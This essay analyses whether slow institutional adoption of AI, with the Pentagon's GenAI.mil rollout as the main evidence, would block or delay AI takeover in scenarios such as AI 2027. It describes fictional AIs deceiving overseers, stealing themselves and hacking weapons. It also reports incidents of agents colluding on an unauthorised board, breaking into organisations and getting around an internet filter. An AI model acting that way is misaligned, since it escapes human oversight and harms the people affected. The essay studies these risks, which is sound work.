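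Accounts of how fast AI was adopted may differ partly because "adoption" can mean access, routine use or authority. People have access to a system when they are allowed to use it, and they use it routinely when they do much of their ordinary work with it. A system has authority when its decisions take effect unless a person steps in. One memo can grant access, but routine use requires thousands of people to change their habits, and authority usually requires commanders, lawyers and engineers to agree to it. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 passes the point of no return with little more than access to senior officials who have got used to consulting it. It needs authority only for the military build-up that follows.

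### A chatbot for three million people

The Pentagon signed contracts in 2025 with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The OpenAI and xAI contracts were worth up to $200 million each, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The department's platform, GenAI.mil, opened on 9 December with a military version of Google's Gemini. Staff saw a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI", and at least one senior Army official wondered whether hackers had put it there. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to log in and make AI part of their work "immediately", according to an official account from Joint Base San Antonio.

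*GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), reported that GenAI.mil had a million users after two months. By then, nearly all the services had made it their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, reported 1.5 million users in June, and Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported almost 1.7 million at the start of July. Officials still gave the figure as 1.7 million at the end of August. By these rounded figures, growth nearly stopped over the summer at a little more than half of the workforce.

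The count also includes anyone who has ever tried the platform. In June, the Department of War (2026) said 1.6 million people had written "tens of millions of prompts" in the first six months. Even 100 million prompts would average only about 60 per user, or two to three a week. Some people presumably use it all day, so many others must hardly use it.

Most of the work is paperwork, and none of the examples here required anyone to give AI power over anything important. A person familiar with the uses at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that AI could help with document-heavy jobs in human resources, logistics and contracting. Officials also use GenAI.mil to draft reports to Congress. Small teams can benefit greatly from such tools quickly. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an AI agent that an Army captain's team built in a tent at Fort Campbell,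 Kentucky, which cut a cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15. The Army also took less than three months to develop a chatbot that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs.

ChatGPT took much longer to arrive, although it was already a familiar product. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced it on 9 February, and *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported its approval on 31 August, 203 days later, after months of security testing. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) notes that the approval covers sensitive but unclassified information. If Agent-5 had started the same procedure in November 2027, when OpenBrain first uses it internally, and taken as long, the Pentagon would have approved it for unclassified work in about June 2028.

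But the user counts don't measure how often the most senior people ask an AI for advice, or how much they rely on the answers. Progress on classified networks is also hard to judge. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that the department signed agreements with eight companies in May 2026 to put AI on these networks, but the agreements are only a first step toward using it there.

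### Orders to hurry

Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026) on 9 January. It sets up seven projects, each under a single leader who must show a working version within six months and report progress monthly. One of them, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Another is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

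The strategy also aims to reduce the usual delays. Hegseth wants the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. An office that refuses the AI staff's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. Commanders who run exercises without meaningful use of AI may have their budgets reviewed.

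Hegseth's reasoning is very close to that of the fictional officials in *AI 2027*. He calls military AI a race and tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define "alignment", and elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" to mean in agreement with a policy. He may have meant either AI with the wrong goals or departments that haven't yet agreed with one another. On either reading, a subordinate would have trouble winning an argument for more testing time.

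An order to adopt AI quickly doesn't ensure that an organisation does so. The strategy promised leading models to all three million staff at every classification level, but almost eight months later ChatGPT had only just become available for unclassified work. This isn't a fair test of the 30-day target, since a new supplier needs more checks than a new version of a model already in use, but it does suggest that leaders' pressure for speed hasn't eliminated security testing. Some of the million people who logged in during the first two months had been ordered to, and the strategy gives offices a reason to exaggerate their progress, because Hegseth wants usage figures to guide future spending.

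### A supplier that might refuse

Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to bar the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Hegseth's strategy gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. In January, Hegseth publicly criticised models that "won't allow you to fight wars". In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

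On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A federal court in California struck down one declaration in August. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judge considered it illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI policy. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other declaration. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Anthropic had challenged that ruling by mid-November.

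The two courts reached different results because the laws differ. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the law in the second case can apply to a supplier without hostile intentions. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The government argued that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable.

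Race pressure did not simply make the Pentagon take the best AI on offer. Hegseth gave up Claude, a leading model, in the middle of what he calls a race, because the model and its maker might refuse requests. He kept the suppliers that accepted his terms. At the end of September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was at the top of the intelligence index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Agent-5 would do well under such a policy, because it never refuses a general's request and the policy contains no test for an AI that obeys now in order to disobey later.

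The dispute also shows roughly how long it takes to remove an AI. Trump's February order gave agencies until the end of September, about seven months, to get rid of one company's products. They could surely move faster in an emergency, but officials who came to distrust a system would still have to replace it everywhere while continuing to work, and the people asking for more time would have good practical reasons.

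### What the military lets AI do

In October, Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, published a survey of ten of the more than 300 AI weapons and tools that the Pentagon is building. They include systems that identify targets automatically, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials in charge had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said that their projects' requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment.

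Ten projects can't represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because trials alone wouldn't expose an AI like Agent-4.

The office that promotes responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest. The race explains only part of this neglect. The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026) reports that the department's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, well before Hegseth's strategy. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

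The most important AI system in regular military use is probably Palantir's Maven Smart System, which commanders use to combine intelligence and follow a battle. Vincent (2026) writes in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that its use has surged across the armed forces in 2026, and the Marine Corps has told units at every level to give authorised staff their own accounts. This is routine, large-scale use in work much closer to combat than travel forms. Neither the GAO survey nor the reporting on Maven establishes that any of these systems is allowed to strike without a person's approval, though secrecy could easily hide one that is.

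Outsiders are also finding it harder to learn who is responsible. Vincent reports that Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't confirm who directs Maven, and an anonymous source said that the director appointed in August had already left the post. The AI office's website now lists only two leaders. The office became the Super Intelligence Office in November because Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office's programmes stayed the same.

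In October, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI-aided tools for deciding which documents are secret. If it succeeds, the department will treat the system as its "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions. The appeal is clear, since the department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. This plan may come closer to giving AI authority than more conspicuous ones, because an AI that shaped classification decisions would also shape what other officials could read.

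New weapons take far longer. In 2025 the GAO found that 79 major weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon was still struggling to deliver technology quickly. The 12-year average comes from very large programmes, so it is relevant to the undersea drones in *AI 2027* but would be a poor guide to how long a software update takes.

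### China and smaller wars

Much less is public about China. The unclassified text of Hegseth's strategy refers to adversaries and enemies but never mentions China and gives no figures for any rival's use of AI. It is evidence of what American leaders believe, or want their staff to believe, rather than of what Chinese commanders are doing. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) says that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge and that AI tested in battle is spreading, but this tells us little about how many Chinese units use AI or how far they trust it. In *AI 2027*, both armies hand power to their AIs at about the same speed, but so far there is almost no public evidence on the Chinese side.

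Kempkey and colleagues focus mainly on smaller wars, including civil and proxy wars. A government that is losing such a war has little time or money, so it may deploy an AI that it would otherwise have kept testing. If the war has killed or scattered its officials, it may also let AI take over their intelligence and coordination work. The confusion of war would make a misbehaving system harder to notice and stop. Many governments could be in this position, since 2024 had 61 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since the data begin in 1946.

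This is their most speculative hypothesis, and they don't try to quantify it. They call the pressure to deploy "plausible but highly conditional". It would be strong if safe systems were much slower or weaker than unsafe ones, and weak if armies at war prefer reliable equipment. The hypothesis also requires that such governments can get a highly capable AI, perhaps because somebody has published one.

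An armed group can take up a new weapon quickly. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. However, the cartels were learning to fly cheap drones, and Kempkey and colleagues say that what has spread so far is human skill. Learning to fly a drone is very different from trusting an AI to choose its targets, as the host countries do in *Rival AIs*.

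### Ordinary firms and AI companies

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. Fortune (2026) reported that 19.5 per cent did in May 2026, slightly fewer than before, compared with 36.1 per cent of establishments with more than 250 employees. Firms expected the overall share to reach 22.7 per cent within six months. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reported that the overall share rose from 18 to 22 per cent over eight months.

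Large companies report that they are adopting AI faster. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of respondents who saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that federal agencies' use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, based on figures the agencies supplied. This looks much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

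By contrast, AI companies report rapid adoption in their own work. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact percentage is open to some doubt. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" for tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

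These figures support the scenarios on internal deployment. Within six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it, while the share of American firms using AI at all rose by a few percentage points. Slow adoption by customers did not slow the developer. The figures don't measure how much control AI is given along with the work. The percentage of merged code, for example, doesn't show whether a real company lets an AI guard its network, as the fictional OpenBrain does.

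### Warnings in the summer of 2026

The scenarios also assume that people who see warning signs will carry on because a rival is close. This was mostly a guess about human nature until 2026, when AI companies had a series of alarming incidents with their own models.

The worst incident was the attack on Hugging Face in July. METR, which investigated it, reported in August that about 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how their test was scored. Later the same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly, as Anadolu Agency reported. It disclosed a fourth case in September. OpenAI's agents had also probed US government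 websites, according to the Associated Press.

These warnings were much clearer than the one in *AI 2027*, where the safety team has only circumstantial evidence about Agent-4. In these incidents, real organisations found intruders on their computers. But the incidents show AI systems pursuing a task past the limits people had set, which is easier to see and agree about than a long-term plan against their developers. They don't show that any of these models had such a plan.

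### What the companies did

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI then released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it said Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking in its own safety rules, and two days later it began giving selected organisations access. It limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The Next Web reported later that month that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested an early version with the safeguards against hacking switched off. That version attacked simulated targets outside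 its task, without being asked, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model.

On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run. Within days it announced a much wider pause on training its most capable models, testing them and running them with access to software tools. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to the probing of government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

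I think the September pause is the best evidence so far against the scenarios' portrayal of companies, because OpenAI stopped despite having close rivals and a great deal of money at stake. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence, since a company can withhold a model from customers and keep using it for research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. The pause, however, affected OpenAI's own use of its models.

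OpenAI also decided on the pause by itself and will decide when to end it. No outsiders had a vote, whereas government employees have one on OpenBrain's committee. Stopping is also easier when the misbehaviour is public and the main competitor has just paused some of its own work. Nobody yet knows how OpenAI would respond to an ambiguous memo about a model that had caused no trouble.

Anthropic had already loosened its written policy in February, when it dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor described the change as a way to avoid slowing down. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenBrain's executives make the same argument in the story. Anthropic's partial pause that summer shows that a company may be more careful than its rules require, but nobody can force it to be.

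### Calls to slow down

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security.

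The evaluators might well catch a problem, but their presence doesn't slow anyone down. The two proposals that would directly affect the pace depend on rivals agreeing, and so far no one has made a binding commitment to either. Race pressure in 2026 seems to leave room for one company to pause for a few weeks by itself, and even to say publicly that everyone should slow down, but a long pause by one company remains very expensive.

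The White House did little to change that. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in early September. Trump responded to the wider debate by saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported, and vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. NDTV Profit noted that the accord is voluntary and no court could enforce it. By then, however, federal regulators had opened an investigation of the leading AI companies.

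Trump's position matches that of the president in the race ending of *AI 2027*, who also prefers to stay ahead. This resemblance shouldn't count for much, because Trump dislikes regulation regardless of any particular warning about misaligned AI. Some events also don't fit a pure race. In September, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, according to Axios. A channel is much less than a treaty, but in the race ending the US government rejects a Chinese offer to negotiate a pause.

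### The dates in AI 2027

In early 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The group estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85 per cent by mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent |
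| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over other American firms | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65 per cent figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group averaged whole categories because nearly half of its individual predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. The group also graded its own predictions, which matters more for its descriptions than for its numbers. It published its figures, several of which are unflattering. For example, AI had sped up AI research less than the scenario supposed, which the group now attributes largely to having overestimated the effect at the start.

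In the story, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027. At 65 per cent of the original pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In the group's model, slower growth in computing power and staff shifted this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The evidence on *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2026 is mixed. The scenario gives the leading company $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. In late September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion, while Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. One of the graders said in a discussion at Second Thoughts that revenue had pulled further ahead of the prediction since the original grading. The scenario also predicts that AI will make research on better algorithms 1.9 times as fast by the end of the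 year. If METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has about doubled is right, that prediction is roughly on time. The scenario's pace also implies that by December AI will reliably complete coding tasks about three working weeks long, but this has become almost impossible to check because METR doesn't trust its own measurements beyond 16 hours.

The narrow gap between companies may matter more for a takeover than any of these, because it gives American companies a reason to hurry regardless of what China does.

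The scenario predicted government contracts too late. It has the Defense Department start working directly with OpenBrain in late 2026, but the real department had signed with four companies more than a year earlier. Its guess that bureaucracy and procurement would then slow the integration fits what happened to ChatGPT. However, the grading covers 2025, when governments hardly appear in the story. The adoption that leads to the takeover comes only after an AI arrives that is far more capable than anything the Pentagon has been offered so far.

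## Would slow adoption block these takeovers or delay them?

The Pentagon opened one chatbot to three million people in a day and then took 203 days to approve another. Whether such delays would protect anyone from a takeover depends on who is slow and when, and the scenarios differ widely on both.

| Scenario | Who adopts the AI? | How long does it take? | When is the point of no return? | What if people refused? |
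|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | The developer, a government project, then the armed forces | Years | None given, because Aschenbrenner describes no takeover | Not discussed |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | OpenBrain, its Oversight Committee and senior officials, then the army, industry and the public | About three months from Agent-4's arrival to officials' use of Agent-5, and most of 2028 for the rest | December 2027, once officials rely on Agent-5 but before the army does | Agent-5 waits or tries a risky coup |
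| U3 | OpenEye's staff and the foreign agencies that steal U3 | A few months | Early 2026, before any army depends on U3 | U3 steals what it needs |
| Sable | Galvanic and its customers, then almost everyone during the epidemic | Days for the first customers | When Sable escapes, before the epidemic | Sable might improve itself inside Galvanic |
| Veld's scenario | DeepCent, then many governments | Under a month for the governments | End of 2028, after they adopt Agent-4, though people keep Earth | Agent-4 hacks weapons and threatens a biological attack |

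Aschenbrenner's essays contain no takeover plot to test. A simple test for the other four scenarios is to delay one group of adopters by two years, change nothing else in the story, and ask what the AI would do. The answers are guesses about fiction, but some are much easier to defend than others.

### A slower developer

In *AI 2027*, each model helps to build the next, so if OpenBrain were slow to use AI in its own research, it wouldn't have Agent-4 by September 2027. If OpenBrain alone held back, DeepCent would overtake it within months and the takeover would probably start in China. If every leading company held back, the same events would happen about two years later. The same applies to U3, whose developer is four months ahead of its competitors.

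The stories would change much more if a company built the AI on schedule but was slow to give it authority. Suppose OpenBrain used Agent-4 for research but left network security to people and older models. Staff who suspected Agent-4 could then investigate it on computers it didn't control. If U3 were also kept out of network security in Clymer's story, it would have to break into OpenEye's data centres while people were still watching, and the plot could well end there.

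In Steven Veld's scenario for the AI Futures Project, Agent-4 uses its security role to let Chinese hackers steal it. Without that role, the President's shutdown order might have eliminated it. DeepCent's own AI would still be misaligned, but it would have to face Elara-3 without Agent-4.

If Galvanic kept Sable from customers for two years, Sable would stay on computers with no internet connection while engineers worked out what it had been thinking about during its test. The delay would help only if Galvanic also didn't ask Sable to improve itself, because Yudkowsky and Soares say that request would have been enough for a takeover.

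An AI developer can move quickly even when other institutions are slow. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. If both matter, AI and the economy have to improve together over a long period. If AI can speed up its own research using the computers a company already has, the time it takes to build factories delays only what happens afterwards.

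*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the human authors checked. It similarly treats how fast capabilities improve and how fast they transform the economy as separate disputes. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

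According to Sarma and colleagues, a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Answers to such surveys change a great deal with the wording, so the 69-year gap is poor evidence of how long adoption will take. Still, the survey suggests that many experts who expect very capable AI within decades don't expect it to take over all work soon afterwards.

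### Slower officials

If senior officials took two years to start consulting Agent-5, people could still stop it after December 2027. Agent-5 would probably wait, but it would also try to shorten the delay. In a summary of the race ending, the AI Futures Project explains that the AI uses its skill at planning and persuasion to make the rollout go smoothly, which isn't very difficult because people wanted the rollout anyway. The two-year delay might therefore last only one year.

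Slower adoption by American officials would barely affect U3, since it already attacks partly because governments won't deploy it. It would lose more if the Israeli, Chinese and Russian agencies left their stolen copies unused, because those copies are the first to run outside OpenEye. U3 would then have to get onto the internet on its own, at greater risk of discovery.

Sable needs governments only once its virus is spreading. If they took two years to hand over their chips, far more people would die, and Sable might lose the workers who keep its data centres running. Slow adoption could therefore make the plan fail, but Sable could anticipate the delay and choose a less deadly virus.

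Slower officials would reduce the AIs' chances of taking over most in Veld's scenario, because after two years Elara-3 would be so far ahead that a takeover would almost certainly fail. But Agent-4 and Deep-2 might attack even if they expected to lose, so slow governments could prevent the takeover but not mass death.

### Slower armies

In *AI 2027*, the armed forces adopt Agent-5 after the point of no return. If they adopted it two years later, human commanders would keep control of their weapons for longer, but they would take orders from politicians who trusted Agent-5, so Agent-5 could wait the extra two years and still take over.

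Sable never needs an army, and U3 controls one by deception. An officer who has never used AI can still obey a forged order in a commander's voice, so slow adoption would not delay U3's war. In Veld's scenario, Agent-4 would have to rely on hacking and would have much less to threaten people with.

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* suggests a more durable kind of military caution. He wants local authorities to run physical security, so that a single AI can't control all of it. In the comments on Kokotajlo's repost of the essay, Lukas Finnveden thought a government might achieve something similar by buying AI from several companies and using different systems in different units.

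Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could arm itself in a way that would still work if OpenBrain's AIs turned out to be misaligned. He expects it not to, because doing so would slow it down in the race with China, officials would already trust the AIs, and the AIs would be very good at lobbying. So far, the Pentagon has acted more as Finnveden hoped. It has agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, although they could all end up supplying similar models for the same jobs.

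Having several suppliers protects people only if at least one of their AIs is loyal. Finnveden himself worries that AIs with entirely different histories could all be misaligned and cooperate against humanity. Kokotajlo adds that a country outside the race would need more than good computer security. Even if France's networks resisted every attack, it would still have to defeat an army of robots built in America and China.

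### Slower factories

The robot economy would probably grow more slowly than *AI 2027* depicts. If output reached a million capable robots a month around 2030 or 2031 instead of in 2028, the attack that the scenario places in 2030 might come two or three years later. People would survive longer, but they would not necessarily regain control, because the AI would still advise the government, run the computers and produce the evidence of its own safety.

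Delay before the point of no return gives people a chance to stop the takeover. Afterwards, it mostly postpones the consequences.

Slower factories would also leave Sable dependent on human workers for longer, and a rival AI could overtake it in that time. U3 builds its own bases in secret, but its orders for machine tools would be easier to notice in a world with little new construction.

In Veld's scenario, slower chip production would delay Consensus-1 and might give people more time to question the deal their AIs had reached. But Elara-3 persuaded the White House to accept the deal, so officials would need a new reason to reopen it.

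### Slower customers

In *AI 2027*, the public gets Agent-5 in 2028, too late for public adoption to affect the takeover. Slower adoption by customers could matter earlier by leaving OpenBrain with less money for data centres. The Plateau scenario in *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), shows how this might work. Firms take years to fit AI into complicated work, the promised economic transformation doesn't arrive, and private funding for enormous new training facilities runs out.

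Slow adoption is only part of the cause in that scenario, because AI also reaches technical limits and the economy weakens. Real companies have had little such trouble. OpenAI's reported revenue and the investment planned for 2026 have grown very quickly even though most American firms still don't use AI.

With fewer commercial users, U3's laboratories would look stranger. If Galvanic's corporate customers waited two years, Sable would lose its escape route. In Veld's scenario, slower adoption might help the misaligned AIs, because without the hospital deaths, NeuroMorph might not have done the extra safety research that helped make Elara-3 a trustworthy replacement for Agent-4.

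### When adoption itself is the takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control to AI without any plot to take it from them. Jedlička (2026) summarises the argument in *Why do we need social singularity?* before criticising it. As AI becomes better than human experts in many connected areas, people lose influence in one area after another. Employers replace workers and then decision-makers, AI-made material changes the culture, and the state becomes an effective bureaucracy run by AI, with no real place for citizens. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and eventually nobody can reverse this.

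Here, each act of adoption transfers a little control to AI, so no AI has to seize it. Slow adoption therefore directly slows this loss of control. If firms and ministries take 50 years instead of 10 to hand over their decisions, people have five times as long to notice and object. If they stop halfway, people keep half of their influence, or at least enough to contest the loss of the rest.

It is also harder to know what to look for in a gradual loss of control. A safety team can find evidence that Agent-4 is disloyal, but here every AI might be doing exactly what its owner asked. A company that holds back will worry about competitors that don't. Slow institutions can postpone this kind of loss for decades, but preventing it requires rules or habits that keep people in charge even when AI is cheaper and better.

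Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the gradual story includes the feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out the feedback that would slow the process. People who lose work or freedom organise against whatever they blame for it. He mentions the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, the attacks on threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who demanded limits on AI during their 2023 strike.

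He also expects this opposition to meet resistance, because people whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a powerful "AI-loyalist" bloc with the companies. Adoption would differ between countries, because the European Union regulates more heavily than the United States, and China's Communist Party can control both deployment and public debate.

The historical examples are good evidence that people will resist, but much weaker evidence that they will succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Because countries differ, people could remain in charge in some of them, but those countries would face pressure from neighbours with richer economies and stronger armies.

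Kulveit and colleagues mostly assume that security forces with AI would contain a revolt, so the order of adoption matters. If police and soldiers are still people when offices become automated, protesters can persuade them or at least make them hesitate. A later public backlash would have much less effect if the security forces were automated first.

Jedlička's main idea, which he calls a "social singularity", is that society may change abruptly because people expect superhuman AI, possibly before anyone builds it. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of AI could have the opposite effect, because people who expect a catastrophe may act to prevent it.

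A social singularity could go further than slow adoption, since an alarmed public might stop AI development as well as refuse AI products. Jedlička doesn't claim to know when this would happen or which side would win. Governments might suppress the unrest and leave AI companies more secure than before. He also accepts that an AI could attempt a takeover regardless of public debate, and that a superintelligence might foresee unrest or start it deliberately.

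### What a few years might be worth

If an AI is plotting a takeover, slow adoption prevents it only if something removes the danger before the delay ends. A small calculation, which is not a forecast, illustrates how much this depends on people using the extra time.

Suppose a misaligned AI can't take over until institutions adopt it, and they hold it up for *D* years. People find and correct the misalignment at a constant yearly rate *h*. In any short period, the chance of a correction is *h* multiplied by the length of that period. The chance that no correction happens during the whole delay is then exp(−*hD*), so the chance that the delay averts the takeover is:

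1 − exp(−*hD*)

| Length of delay | *h* = 0.05 | *h* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 203 days, as for ChatGPT at the Pentagon | 3% | 15% |
| 1 year | 5% | 26% |
| 5 years | 22% | 78% |
| 10 years | 39% | 95% |

Nobody knows the real value of *h*. The lower rate might fit an AI that hides well inside a company that ignores warnings. The higher one is closer to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where dozens of outside researchers question copies of the AI. An even chance of averting the takeover requires a delay of almost 14 years at the lower rate and a little over two years at the higher one.

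The delay does not reduce the risk from an AI that can take over without adoption. If half of all misaligned AIs could do this, as U3 does, the five-year figures would halve, to 11 and 39 per cent.

The rate *h* also depends on people both discovering the problem and acting on it, and either step can fail. OpenBrain's safety team, for example, finds evidence against Agent-4, but the committee votes to continue. If researchers discovered misalignment at a rate of 0.3 a year and leaders acted on half of the discoveries, *h* would be 0.15. A five-year delay would then avert 53 per cent of takeovers instead of 78 per cent.

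The constant rate is the least realistic assumption. An AI that keeps improving during the delay will probably get better at hiding. If *h* starts at 0.3 and halves every year, five years of delay avert the takeover 34 per cent of the time, and an unlimited delay averts it no more than 35 per cent of the time. Most of the benefit comes in the first two years. If research on reading AI models improves faster than the AI's ability to deceive, *h* rises instead and later years of delay become more valuable.

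Slow adoption therefore helps much more when development is slow too. Sarma and colleagues describe the view that a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates research from superintelligence, because limits in hardware, data or theory would slow progress. Critics reply that very capable AI would find ways around those limits. If the first view is right, researchers might have ten years to study a system that isn't yet much cleverer than they are.

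The calculation leaves out several other possibilities:

- The AI may attack early because it fears discovery or replacement.
- The model that replaces it may also be misaligned, or another company may build a misaligned one.
- People may learn about faults mainly by using AI, in which case slower adoption lowers *h*.
- After the point of no return, finding the problem may no longer allow anyone to correct it.

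It also treats the delay as fixed, although Agent-5 would try to shorten it and Sable's virus nearly eliminates it.

### Using the time to build something better

The most convincing way to use a delay to improve safety is to replace the dangerous AI with one that people have good reason to trust. OpenBrain does this with Safer-1 in the slowdown ending, and the White House tries to do it with Elara-3. In both cases, people need to keep the older system out of important work long enough to test its replacement.

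A trustworthy AI from another company might also help. Kokotajlo fears that it would come too late if it were six months behind a misaligned superintelligence, because the stronger AI could sabotage the defenders' work or think of a plan they had missed. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead, but he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than that.

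Tom Davidson disagreed. He thought a six-month disadvantage would be fine because physical infrastructure takes years to spread. He took this as a reason to keep several AI projects instead of merging them.

Slow adoption supports Davidson's argument about factories and armies. If a new weapons plant takes two years to build, an AI that is six months ahead in the laboratory gains little physical power. Slow adoption supports his argument less on hacking, where a six-month lead could be decisive. In 2025 the gaps between the leading American companies were well under Kokotajlo's three months, but nobody knows whether any of them would have a trustworthy AI when it mattered.

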